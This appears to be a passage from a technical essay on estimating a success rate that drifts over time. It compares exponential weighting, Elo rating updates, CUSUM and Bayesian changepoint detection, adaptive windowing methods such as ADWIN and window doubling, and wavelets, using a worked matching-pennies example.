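*Optimality and robustness of combinations of moving averages* derives the best way to combine a long moving average with a shorter one, and finds that the combination's error variance is only marginally greater than that of exponential weighting. The combined weights fall in two steps, which seems to be enough to capture most of the benefit of forgetting gradually.

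The best method can still depend on how the rate changes. *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2011) analyses a series whose average level shifts. When the shifts were random, exponential weighting had the smallest forecast error, followed by a rolling window and then an average of forecasts from different windows. No method was clearly best when the shifts were treated as fixed events.

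### The error that never goes away

When the success rate is constant, an estimate with a fixed learning rate eventually stops getting more precise. At α = 0.02 and a success rate of 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.05 after a few hundred rounds and still 0.05 after ten thousand, when the average of all outcomes would have a standard deviation of 0.005. The estimate keeps moving because each new outcome shifts it by 2% of the gap between that outcome and the current estimate, however many rounds came before.

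The same update gives the average of all outcomes if the player uses a learning rate of 1/t in round t. The first outcome then replaces the starting guess, the second moves the estimate halfway to that outcome, and the hundredth moves it 1% of the way.

A fixed α also adjusts too slowly at the start. At α = 0.02 the starting guess, usually made without any data, still has a weight of 13% after 100 rounds. *Statistical Foundations of Exponential Smoothing* (Snyder, 1988) shows that a fixed α is optimal only in large samples, unless the starting guess is perfect, which is unlikely. In small samples the Kalman filter uses a learning rate that changes from round to round and approaches a constant.

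If the player starts with no information about the rate, and the steps are 0.01 as before, the filter's learning rate is 1 in the first round, about 0.10 in the tenth, 0.026 in the fiftieth and 0.0205 in the hundredth, when it is almost at its final value. The player in effect averages all outcomes equally at first, and discounts the old ones only once there are enough of them for drift to matter.

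### Discounted counts of successes and failures

For wins and losses, the player can get much the same behaviour by counting. The player keeps one total for wins and one for losses. Each round, the player multiplies both totals by 1 − α and then adds 1 to the total that matches the outcome. The estimate is the win total divided by the sum of the two. After the forty rounds of matching pennies with α = 0.1, the totals are about 4.4 wins and 5.5 losses, and the estimate is again 0.44.

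If both totals start at zero, early outcomes have more influence on the estimate. The learning rate in any round is 1 divided by the sum of the totals, so it is 1 in the first round and falls towards α. With α = 0.02, it is 0.11 in the tenth round and 0.023 in the hundredth, close to the Kalman filter's values.

The two totals also show how uncertain the estimate is. Statisticians often represent beliefs about a success rate with a beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of past successes and failures. Shrinking both parameters by the same factor leaves the expected rate unchanged but widens the distribution, which is a reasonable way to represent a rate that may have moved in an unknown direction. *Non-Gaussian structural time series models* (1991), a doctoral thesis from the London School of Economics, builds models on this principle for wins and losses and several other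 kinds of data. In these models, the average changes in a way that mimics a random walk, and all the forecasts use exponential weights.

At α = 0.02 the totals add up to about 50, half the effective memory of 99. A player who treats them as a real sample of 50 outcomes gets a variance of about 0.005. Half of this comes from chance, and the other half matches the error from drift if the rate follows the random walk for which α = 0.02 is the best learning rate. If the rate is constant, the counts overstate the variance by a factor of two.

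### Chess ratings

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, applies the same update to a rating instead of a probability. If a player is rated D points above the opponent, the usual formula for the player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the game, the player's rating changes by K times the difference between the actual and expected scores.

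Between equal players, each rating point changes the expected score by about ln(10)/1600, or 0.00144. A game that changes the rating by K times the surprise therefore changes the player's estimated chance of winning by about 0.00144K times the surprise, so the learning rate α is about 0.00144K.

The international chess federation, FIDE, sets K in its rating regulations. The version FIDE (2023) approved has applied since March 2024, and the decisions FIDE (2026) published up to its General Assembly in September 2026 do not change K.

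| K | Players | α | Effective memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | New players until they complete 30 games, and players under 2300 until the end of the year they turn 18 | 0.058 | 34 games |
| 20 | Other players who have never reached 2400 | 0.029 | 68 games |
| 10 | Players whose published rating has ever reached 2400 | 0.014 | 138 games |

The higher K for newcomers works like the Kalman filter's early learning rate. After 30 games against opponents of similar strength, about 17% of any error in a newcomer's first rating remains at K = 40, compared with 42% at K = 20.

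Muth's formula implies that, for small steps, a given K is best if the player's strength moves randomly by about K/2 rating points per game. K = 40 suits a player whose strength moves by about 20 points per game, or 200 points over a hundred games, which seems plausible for a child who is learning quickly. K = 20 suits a movement of about 100 points over a hundred games, which seems like a lot for an experienced adult.

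FIDE publishes a new rating list each month and adds up a player's results since the last one. If K times the number of games in that period exceeds 700, FIDE lowers K until the product is at most 700. A player with K = 20 who plays 50 games in a month therefore gets K = 14. Between equal players, the limit corresponds to a combined learning rate of 0.00144 × 700, or almost exactly 1, so one month's results can at most replace the old rating. Without a limit, a very busy month could push the rating past the level that the month's results suggest.

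Ratings keep fluctuating even when nobody's strength changes. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, gives the variance of a settled rating as about sK/2, where s is 174 on the chess scale. At K = 20 the standard deviation is about 42 points, which changes the chance of beating an equal opponent by 0.06. The formula for exponential weights also gives 0.06 when α = 0.029. In Szczecinski's simulations of thirty players with constant strength, the variance was about 1,762 for an average K of 20, compared with a predicted 1,740, and about 5,807 for K = 60, compared with a predicted 5,220. The simulated games had no draws. Draws are common in real chess and make scores less variable, so real ratings probably fluctuate somewhat less.

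Szczecinski also suggests a rating gap of at least √(Ks) before we confidently call one player better, which corresponds to a probability of about 84% that the higher-rated player is better. For K = 10, which applies to all the top players, the gap is about 42 points. Neighbours among the top twenty in FIDE's March 2026 list were less than 20 points apart, so their order is weak evidence of which is stronger.

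Mathematicians have proved that the method itself causes these fluctuations. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) shows that with a fixed K the ratings approach a stable distribution exponentially fast, and that this distribution shrinks to the true strengths only as K goes to zero. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) shows that the average rating differs from the true strength even with only two players.

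The bias arises because the stronger player's expected score rises more slowly as the rating gap grows. Once the ratings have settled, their average change is zero, so that player's average expected score equals the true one. But overestimating the gap raises the expected score by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so the average gap has to be slightly too wide for the errors to balance. An exponential average of wins and losses has no such bias when the success rate is constant, because it estimates the probability directly.

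Anyone who uses ratings to predict results should therefore move the predictions somewhat towards 50%. In Szczecinski's simulations, this improved predictions at K = 60 but did not improve them meaningfully at K = 20.

All these memory lengths assume evenly matched players. If a player expects to score 0.9, the curve is only 36% as steep, and K = 20 gives an effective memory of about 192 games instead of 68. The memory lengths also assume a different opponent each time, whose own rating is roughly right. If two players with K = 20 play only each other, every game moves their ratings in opposite directions, so the gap between them changes twice as fast. The learning rate doubles to 0.058, and the effective memory falls to 34 games.

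## Detecting a change and starting again

A fixed learning rate discounts old outcomes at the same pace whether or not anything has changed. If the success rate stays constant for long stretches and then changes abruptly, a fixed learning rate wastes data while the success rate is constant and reacts slowly after the change. The alternative is to keep every outcome until there is good evidence of a change, and then drop everything from before it. This requires a test that the player can run after every round.

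### The cumulative-sum test

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the standard test in 1954. The player names two rates, the usual one and a lower one to watch for, say 0.6 and 0.4. A loss has probability 0.4 at the usual rate and 0.6 at the lower one, so it is 1.5 times as likely if the rate has fallen. A win is 1.5 times as likely if it has not. Taking logarithms makes the evidence from separate rounds add up, and ln(1.5) is 0.405. The test then works as follows:

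1. Start with a score of zero.
2. Add 0.405 after a loss and subtract 0.405 after a win.
3. If the score drops below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, conclude that the rate has fallen.

When the success rate is 0.6, the score falls by an average of 0.081 per round, and the floor in step 3 keeps it near zero. When the rate is 0.4, it rises by an average of 0.081 per round. This number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates, which measures the average evidence from one outcome.

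Without the floor, later losses would first have to cancel out the wins from a good spell. The player in the forty rounds of matching pennies won 21 of the first 30, and would then have needed twelve more losses than wins to get back to zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, that the floored score equals the strongest evidence for a change at any single past date. The most likely date for the change is just after the score was last at zero.

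In this example every step has the same size, so the score is a count of net losses. It never exceeds one in the first thirty rounds. Over the last ten it is 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4. With a threshold of four net losses, the player raises the alarm in round 38 and dates the change to round 33. In the story where the rate drops after round 30, that date is two rounds late.

### False alarms and delay

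A threshold of four is too low for most purposes. The table gives exact averages for this test in the worst case, where the score is at zero when the rate falls.

| Threshold, in net losses | Rounds between false alarms at 0.6 | Rounds to detect a fall to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 12 |
| 7 | 206 | 26 |
| 11 | 1,227 | 45 |
| 18 | 22,063 | 80 |

Each extra net loss in the threshold eventually multiplies the time between false alarms by 1.5 but adds only about five rounds to the delay, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives the general rule that a threshold of ln(γ) guarantees an average of at least γ rounds between false alarms, with a delay of about ln(γ) divided by the divergence. For γ = 1,000, the delay is about 6.9/0.081, or 85 rounds.

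The true delay is about half that. A threshold of ln(1000), or 18 net losses, produces a false alarm only once in 22,000 rounds. A player who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 rounds can use a threshold of ten or eleven net losses and detect the fall in about 43 rounds. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) notes that a similar formula can be inaccurate unless false alarms are very rare.

Small changes are much harder to detect. If the rate falls from 0.6 to 0.55, a loss becomes only 1.125 times as likely, and the divergence drops to 0.0051. The fall is a quarter of the size, but each outcome gives about a sixteenth of the evidence. The formula gives a delay of about 1,340 rounds, while a test designed for these two rates takes about 240. The gap between the two figures is wider here because the score moves in small steps and takes longer to climb by chance, so the player can use a lower threshold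 without causing more false alarms.

A delay of 240 rounds is longer than many games. It does little harm to the estimate, since the old success rate differs from the new one by only 0.05 and a player would often do best to keep the old outcomes anyway. The delay matters more if the break-even rate lies between 0.55 and 0.6, because the player then keeps choosing a losing action.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that Page's test has the shortest average delay in detecting a change, in the limit of very rare false alarms. Lorden calculated that average under the worst possible earlier outcomes. Xie and colleagues add that a slightly modified version of the test is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate. These results assume that the player knows the success rates before and after the change.

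### When the player does not know the rates

If only the new rate is unknown, the player can compute the score for many possible new rates and use the highest score. Xie and colleagues note that this usually requires going back over old outcomes, because a single running score is no longer enough.

Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, handle the case where the success rates before and after the change are both unknown. After each round, they split the record at every possible point and use Fisher's exact test to measure how surprising the division of successes between the two parts would be if the rate had never changed. The test takes the total number of successes as given, so it does not need the rate. They raise an alarm if the most surprising split passes a threshold, which they set by simulating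 a million sequences of 2,000 outcomes. The ADWIN algorithm also compares parts of the record, and shortens its window when two parts differ enough.

The simulated changes were rises in the success rate, but swapping wins and losses turns them into falls. The table gives the average delay, in rounds, in detecting a change, with about one false alarm per 500 to 600 rounds. In the last column, the player used the cumulative-sum test but assumed that the success rates before and after the change were both 0.1 lower than they were.

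| Fall | Both rates known | Neither known, fall after 300 rounds | Neither known, fall after 50 rounds | Wrong rates assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 31 | 34 | 84 | 89 |
| 0.6 to 0.5 | 71 | 98 | 239 | 482 |

After 300 rounds the player has a good estimate of the old rate, and not knowing it exactly adds little delay. After 50 rounds the estimate is poor, and the delay roughly triples. The delay of 482 rounds is close to the time between false alarms, which means the test is not detecting the fall. The player built the test to notice a drop from 0.5 to 0.4, so a true rate of 0.5 looks normal.

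### What the player has after an alarm

Ross and colleagues restart the test at the estimated time of the change and discard all earlier data. In the matching pennies example, an alarm in round 38 leaves only rounds 33 to 38. The player won one of those six rounds, so the estimated success rate is 0.17, while the true rate in the example is 0.3.

Estimates based on the rounds leading up to an alarm are too extreme on average, because the test raises an alarm only when recent outcomes look bad. With a threshold of eleven net losses, the stretch between the count's last zero and the alarm averages about 32 rounds and contains about 11 wins, a rate of 0.33. This is too low if the rate has fallen to 0.4, and much too low if the alarm is false and the rate is still 0.6.

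The outcomes in that stretch can't help the player tell a true alarm from a false one. Every path from zero to the threshold consists of eleven losses plus equal numbers of wins and losses. A win and a loss together have probability 0.6 × 0.4 at either rate, so the stretch has the same distribution whether the alarm is true or false. The player has to wait for new outcomes or consider the ones from before the last zero.

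### A probability for every possible date

Instead of waiting for an alarm, the player can keep a running probability that a change has happened. *Quickest Change Detection* describes the simplest version, in which one change happens at an unknown time, with a constant chance per round called the hazard rate. The probability then rises both because outcomes look different and because time passes. With a hazard rate of 0.01 and a fall in the success rate from 0.6 to 0.55, the player learns about twice as much from the passage of time as from the outcomes.

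Two pairs of researchers extended this to any number of changes and unknown rates in 2007, independently of each other, as *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes. They were Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, and Fearnhead and Liu, in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*. Their method uses the idea of a run, meaning the rounds since the latest change. The player doesn't know when the current run began, so for every possible starting round the player keeps a probability and a count of wins and losses since then. Each round goes like this:

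1. Multiply every run's probability by 1 minus the hazard rate, and give the hazard rate itself to a new run that starts now.
2. See the outcome, and multiply each run's probability by the chance that its own counts gave to that outcome.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Add the outcome to every run's counts.

If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start of a run, the chance of winning the next round after w wins in n rounds is (w + 1)/(n + 2).

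Take matching pennies from round 31, with a hazard rate of 0.05. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the player knows that the rate did not change in the first thirty rounds, which had 21 wins and 9 losses. Before round 31, the old run has probability 0.95 and a new run has 0.05. The player then loses. The old run gave a loss a chance of 10/32, and the new run gave it 1/2. The products are 0.297 and 0.025, and rescaling them gives 0.92 and 0.08. The next three rounds work the same way:

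| After round | Outcome | No change | Run began in 31 | In 32 | In 33 | In 34 | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | loss | 0.92 | 0.08 | – | – | – | 0.64 |
| 32 | win | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – | 0.67 |
| 33 | loss | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 | – | 0.61 |
| 34 | loss | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Two losses in a row lower the probability of no change from 0.92 to 0.69. By round 40 that probability is 0.42, and the estimated rate is 0.46, just below break-even.

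Each run's estimate is nearly the average of a window starting where the run does, so the overall estimate is a mixture of windows, weighted by their probabilities. Every window includes the latest outcome, but only the longest includes the first thirty. After round 40, the latest outcome has a weight of about 0.094, the one from round 35 about 0.046, and each of the first thirty about 0.010. These weights fall with age, much as exponential weights do, but they also depend on the outcomes. If the player had won seven of the last ten rounds, the longest window would have kept most of the probability, and the latest outcome would count about three times as much as each of the first thirty, instead of about nine times.

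Adams and MacKay applied the method to measurements from drilling a well, daily changes in the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters. In the drilling data, the likely run length dropped to zero where the measurements visibly jumped. They fixed the hazard rate in advance, at 1/250 for the drilling and Dow Jones data and 1/1000 for the coal-mining data, and reported no comparison with other rates or methods.

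### The wrong hazard rate, and gradual change

The choice of hazard rate can change the decision. With a hazard rate of 0.05, the estimated success rate after the same forty rounds is 0.46, and the player should stop showing heads. With 0.01, the probability that nothing has changed is about 0.82 and the estimate is 0.55, so the player should keep showing heads. A hazard rate of 0 makes the estimate the average of the whole record, and a hazard rate of 1 makes it ignore all earlier outcomes.

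*Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats the hazard rate as a setting that controls the method's sensitivity. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2019) warns that unsuitable settings make predictions worse and the inferred run lengths less precise. Fearnhead and Liu's algorithm requires such settings to be known in advance. Caron, Doucet and Gottardo call this a severe limitation in *On-line changepoint detection and parameter estimation with application to genomic data*, and extend the algorithm to estimate the settings as the data arrive.

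Even so, a player learns the hazard rate slowly, because each change is only one observation of it. If a player has seen two changes in 100 rounds and knows when they happened, the 95% interval for the hazard rate runs from about 0.002 to 0.07. Both 0.01 and 0.05 are well inside that interval, and in matching pennies they lead to opposite choices.

In both papers, the hazard rate can depend on how long the current run has lasted, which would suit an opponent who tends to change habits after about twenty rounds.

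Gradual change is a more basic problem, since the method assumes a constant rate within each run. Steady drift violates that assumption in every run, but the evidence against a long run builds up slowly. If the rate drifts by 0.002 per round, it moves by 0.2 over 100 rounds, yet the outcomes are only about 1.6 times as likely under two separate averages, one for each half, as under a single average. With a low hazard rate, that is too little evidence to end the run. The player may therefore go on averaging 100 rounds or more, although the best window for this drift is about 50. Fearnhead and Liu's version could reduce the problem, because it allows other models within each run, such as a line instead of a constant.

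The exact calculation also takes longer as the game goes on, because every round adds another possible starting date. Fearnhead and Liu keep a limited number of dates and randomly drop some of the unlikely ones, so that the probabilities stay right on average. Adams and MacKay drop the longest runs once their combined probability falls below a small threshold such as 0.0001.

### Old outcomes and the requirement of total evidence

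The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that anyone who applies inductive logic must use all the available evidence. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* states the principle in terms of belief: people should base their degrees of belief on their total evidence. A player who averages the last ten outcomes and ignores thirty others seems to violate this principle.

It is not obvious why we should be required to use all the available evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the debate. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised the problem for those who regard probability as a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, a horse's chance of winning given its jockey and its chance given everything we know about the race are both correct, so Ayer asked why we should base our bets on the second.

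In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof that making a free observation before choosing an action never lowers a player's expected payoff. A player who does not look picks the one action that is best on average. A player who looks can pick the best action for each possible result, and can still pick the original action every time. Looking therefore raises the expected payoff if some result would change the choice. Good applied the same argument to evidence the player already has, treating the record as something the player can consult, "provided that the cost is negligible". Torsell shows that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson had published related arguments in 1931.

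Good's proof does not require equal weights, and one of Hosiasson's examples shows why. Someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But the card has a mark on its back, and only one in five marked cards is a jack, queen or king, so the better figure is 1/5. Someone who uses 1/5 has not ignored the composition of the pack, which no longer matters once we know about the mark. In the same way, if the player knows that the opponent changed habits after round 30, and that the old habits had no bearing on the new ones, the first thirty outcomes don't matter for the current rate.

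The player usually doesn't know whether or when the rate has changed. The run-length calculation then uses old outcomes both to estimate the current rate, if nothing has changed, and to judge whether anything has changed. In matching pennies, the player won 21 of the first 30 rounds, so three wins in the last ten suggest that the rate has fallen. If the player had won only nine of the first 30, the same three wins would suggest a constant rate of about 0.3, and the estimate would rest on all 40 rounds. A ten-round window gives 0.30 in both cases. In the second case it discards three quarters of the useful data, so its standard deviation is 0.145, compared with 0.072 for the full record.

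The full calculation meets Carnap's requirement, and it gives old outcomes less weight only because they may reflect a rate that has since changed. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, argues that meeting the requirement needs no special rule, since coherent probabilities already reflect everything a person considers relevant. A hard window approximates the full calculation, and is exactly right only if the player knows when the rate last changed and the old rate gives no information about the new one.

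The approximation can still be reasonable. Without it, someone playing quickly would have to update dozens of probabilities every round, so Good's condition about the effort of using evidence matters. Suppes points out that statisticians often use procedures that omit some of the data because using all of it would be too unwieldy.

Good's proof also measures the benefit by the player's own probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, using more evidence can produce a worse estimate, as it does for a player who assumes a constant rate and averages all forty rounds. The standard run-length calculation has a similar weakness because it assumes that each new rate is unrelated to the last. If an opponent's changes are usually small, the old rate is good evidence about the new one, and a player who follows the calculation will discard too much evidence after every change.

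## Letting the data set the window

Each method so far needs a number that the player does not observe, such as the speed of drift for a fixed window or the hazard rate for a run-length calculation. Other methods use the outcomes to decide how far back to look. The player starts with the most recent outcomes, adds older ones, and stops when the older ones look too different. The player still has to choose a threshold for this difference, and published thresholds range from less than two to more than forty standard deviations of chance variation.

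### Testing every split

The best-known of these methods is ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing*. The player keeps a window that grows by one outcome per round, and updates it like this:

1. Add the latest outcome.
2. Split the window at every possible point into an older part with n₀ outcomes and a newer part with n₁, and compare their averages.
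3. If the averages differ by more than a threshold at any split, drop the oldest outcome and repeat step 2.
4. Once no split exceeds its threshold, use the average of the remaining window.

The threshold for a window of n outcomes is

√(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here δ is the largest chance the player will accept, in any one round, of dropping outcomes when the rate has not changed. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent outcomes is likely to fall from its expected value. The n inside the logarithm allows for the many splits the player tests. Bifet and Gavaldà prove that the chance of a mistaken cut is at most δ. They also prove that if the true averages on the two sides of a split differ by more than twice the threshold, the player drops the older side with probability at least 1 − δ.

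In the forty rounds of matching pennies, the player won 70% of the first thirty and 30% of the last ten. With δ = 0.05, the threshold at that split is 0.73. The difference is only 0.4, so the player keeps all forty rounds and the estimate stays at 0.60. If there had been 300 earlier rounds at 70%, about 36 rounds at 30% would have triggered a cut. With only thirty earlier rounds, the threshold at that split never falls below 0.43, so no number of later rounds at exactly 30% would trigger one. This does little harm in the long run, since thirty old outcomes barely affect an estimate that includes several hundred new ones.

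Steady drift is a harder case. If the rate drifts by d per round, the average rates on the two sides of any split differ by d × n/2. Ignoring chance, the window stops growing when this difference reaches the threshold for a split in the middle, at a length of about 2 × (ln(4n/δ)/d²)^(1/3). This is the cube-root rule again, without the player needing to know d, but the logarithm makes the window much too long. For a drift of 0.002 per round, the window is about 270 outcomes when the best length is about 50, and the error is about 0.27 instead of 0.086. Chance will sometimes trigger a cut earlier, so the real window is somewhat shorter.

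Bifet and Gavaldà also give a threshold that uses the variance of the outcomes in the window, which helps in long windows when the rate is near 0 or 1. To save memory, they store outcomes in blocks of increasing size and test only the splits between blocks.

### Doubling the window

In 2019 Hanneke and Yang posed an open problem about learning from drifting data: can a learner choose the number of past observations nearly as well as someone who knows the size of the drift? Mazzetto and Upfal showed that this is possible with a simple procedure:

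1. Start with r = 1.
2. Compare the average of the last r outcomes with the average of the last 2r.
3. If they differ by at most 4S(r), double r and repeat step 2, as long as the record contains 2r outcomes.
4. Otherwise stop, and use the average of the last r outcomes.

S(r) is a cautious limit on the chance error of an average of r outcomes:

S(r) = [C₁ + C₂√(2 ln(π²/(6δ))) + C₂√(2 ln(log₂ r + 10))] / √r.

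For wins and losses, C₁ can be 1/2, because the expected chance error of the average is at most 1/(2√r). C₂ can be 1/√2, by a Hoeffding-type bound. The term with δ makes the limit hold with high probability, and the last term makes it hold for every window length at once.

Their theorem bounds the error when the outcomes are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times the sum of two terms, taken at the window length r that makes the sum smallest. The first term is the chance error of an average of r outcomes, and the second is the largest difference between the current success rate and any rate in the last r rounds. Because the player doesn't know the drift, the chance error includes a small extra term, which grows like the square root of the logarithm of the logarithm of r. If the rate never changes, the player does almost as well as someone who averages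 the whole record.

This works without measuring the drift because the player only needs to know whether doubling the window is worthwhile.

Doubling the window from r rounds to 2r cuts the chance error by about 29%. It also increases the bias, but by no more than the gap between the average rate over the last r rounds and the average rate over the last 2r. The player can estimate this gap, since both averages cover many rounds. If the observed gap is at most 4S(r), the true gap is at most about 5.7S(r), after allowing for chance error in both averages. Mazzetto and Upfal give the chance error a weight of 21 in their bound, so the 29% cut lowers the bound by about 6S(r), which is more than the added bias. If the observed gap is more than 4S(r), the rate must have differed from its current value by more than S(r) at some point in the last 2r rounds, and any longer window risks a substantial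 bias.

### Why the proof's constants are too cautious

The last r outcomes are half of the last 2r, so the two averages can differ by at most 0.5. With δ = 0.05, the threshold 4S(r) is 0.512 at r = 1,024 and 0.364 at r = 2,048. Even if a player switched from winning every game to losing every game, the doubling could not stop before r = 2,048, and stopping there requires a record of at least 4,096 games.

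In practice it takes even longer to notice a change, because the switch is rarely exactly r games ago. After a long run of wins, the player would have to lose about 1,490 games in a row before the doubling stopped early. The window would then be 2,048 games, and the estimated success rate would be 0.27.

The guarantee is similarly weak for short records. The error bound in the proof is at least 21S(r), which exceeds 1 until r is about 7,500. An estimate of a probability can't be off by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for shorter windows.

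If the rate is constant at 0.5, the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.354/√r. The threshold is about 46 times as large because the proof uses a worst-case limit on the chance error, adds an allowance for checking every window length, and multiplies the result by four. The large threshold is harmless in a theorem about how the error shrinks as the record grows, but a player needs a smaller one.

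A natural replacement is a fixed number of standard deviations of the gap. The table shows the shortest window at which the doubling would normally stop, in the favourable case where the rate fell exactly that many rounds ago.

| Fall in success rate | Proof's constants | Three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 2,048 | 8 |
| 0.7 to 0.3 | 8,192 | 32 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 32,768 | 128 |

The player then has to check how often the rule stops by mistake. A record of 1,024 rounds at a constant rate of 0.5 involves ten comparisons. A threshold of two standard deviations stops the doubling early in about 30% of such records, and a threshold of three does so in less than 2%. The best way to pick the threshold is to simulate games of the expected length at a constant rate. If the success rate is near 0 or 1, the player should also use the smaller variance at that rate. The theorem no longer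 covers the rule after these changes, but the reasoning behind it still applies.

The comparisons for the forty rounds of matching pennies are as follows, with the standard deviation calculated for a constant rate of 0.5.

| r | Average of last r | Gap to average of last 2r | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.500 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.500 | +0.250 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
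| 8 | 0.250 | −0.188 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.438 | −0.125 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 0.563 | – | – |

No gap reaches two standard deviations, so even a recalibrated rule uses the last 32 rounds and estimates 0.56. A threshold low enough to stop at r = 8 would barely exceed the gap at r = 1, where the player compares one outcome with two.

*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) replaces the fixed limit on chance error with one estimated from the data. This matters when a round can end in many ways, as when an opponent has hundreds of possible moves but mostly uses a few. The older rule requires the number of possible outcomes in advance and treats them all as if they were about equally likely. For wins and losses the improvement is small, because the estimated part of the new limit is (√p + √(1 − p))/√r, where p is the observed success rate, and this is always between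 1/√r and 1.41/√r.

### Comparing with every shorter window

Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare each window with every shorter one, not only the window half its length. A window of k outcomes is admissible if, for every shorter window of i outcomes, the decision based on the last k outcomes does nearly as well on the last i as the decision based on those i alone. The player uses the longest admissible window.

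Because the test compares the quality of decisions, it also works for problems such as deciding how many nurses to schedule. For a success rate with squared error, the test requires the average of the last k outcomes to differ from the average of the last i by at most √(2C·L/i), where L is the logarithm of the number of rounds plus a small constant, and the player chooses C.

In matching pennies, L is about 3.95. With C = 0.3, a value from one of Huang and Wang's simulations, the estimate from a longer window can differ from the estimate from the last eight rounds by at most 0.54. The full record differs by 0.35, so the player keeps all forty rounds. With C = 0.1, the limit is 0.31 and the full record fails, but a window of 34 rounds passes, and the estimate only falls to 0.56. The player picks the longest window that passes, so the estimate tends to have as much bias as the limit allows.

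Huang and Wang's guarantee covers the whole game. They divide the game into stretches, where the rate can vary by up to about 1/√L within a stretch of L rounds. The total squared error is at most proportional to the number of stretches, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can do better in general. Counting stretches is more lenient than adding up every movement of the rate. A rate that alternates between 0.50 and 0.51 for 10,000 rounds moves a total of 100, but the whole game counts as one stretch.

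They tested a faster version, which tries only about log₂ n window lengths per round, against fixed windows. In simulations with abrupt changes at irregular intervals and up to 8,000 rounds, it had a lower total error than all four fixed windows. The results on real data were closer:

- **Electricity.** They predicted daily demand in the Australian state of Victoria from the weather, over 1,760 days from 2016 to 2020. Of seven fixed windows between 1 and 1,826 days, the best was 30 days, and the adaptive rule did about as well.
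- **Nurse staffing.** They chose weekly staffing levels from New York City's emergency visits for vomiting, from 2019 to 2023. A shortage of nurses cost more than a surplus. The adaptive rule reduced the cost by 3% to 64% compared with seven fixed windows between 1 and 208 weeks.

Matching the best fixed window is a good result, because nobody knows the best one in advance. But Huang and Wang set C separately for each task, at 0.3 and 0.5 in the simulations, 10 for electricity and 5 for staffing. These values are not directly comparable, because the tasks' losses are in different units. Huang and Wang acknowledge that good thresholds depend on the noise level and other properties of the problem, and they leave setting them from the data to future work.

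### Estimating without a single window

*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses wavelets instead of choosing a window. Wavelets are a standard signal-processing tool for splitting a record into differences at several time scales. The simplest kind, Haar wavelets, uses the same gaps as the doubling rule. In the matching pennies table, adding all five gaps to the average of the last 32 rounds gives 0, the latest outcome. The wavelet estimate is somewhere between that average and the latest outcome.

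The player shrinks every gap towards zero by a fixed number of its standard deviations, sets any smaller gap to zero, and adds the remaining gaps to the long average. With a threshold of one standard deviation, the gaps at r = 2 and r = 4 become zero, and those at r = 1, 8 and 16 shrink to −0.146, −0.063 and −0.037. The estimate is then 0.563 − 0.246, or about 0.32. With the threshold from the theory, which is more than five standard deviations here, all the gaps become zero and the estimate is 0.56. The doubling rule stops at the first large gap and ignores all data from before that point, whereas wavelets let the player keep using the other scales after a large gap at one of them.

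Baby and colleagues prove that Haar wavelets match the guarantee of Mazzetto and Upfal's rule up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the record's length. More complex wavelets can also represent smooth trends, which an average can only follow with a lag.

They tested both kinds on 500 noisy observations of two artificial signals, one set to 0 or 1 by coin flips and one that oscillated at a changing speed. The table gives mean squared errors when the standard deviation of the noise was known. A noise level of 1 means the noise was uniform between −1 and 1.

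| Signal | Noise level | Doubling rule | Haar wavelets | Smoother wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.2 | 0.205 | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| Coin flips | 1 | 0.214 | 0.174 | 0.212 |
| Oscillating | 0.2 | 0.511 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| Oscillating | 1 | 0.508 | 0.155 | 0.129 |

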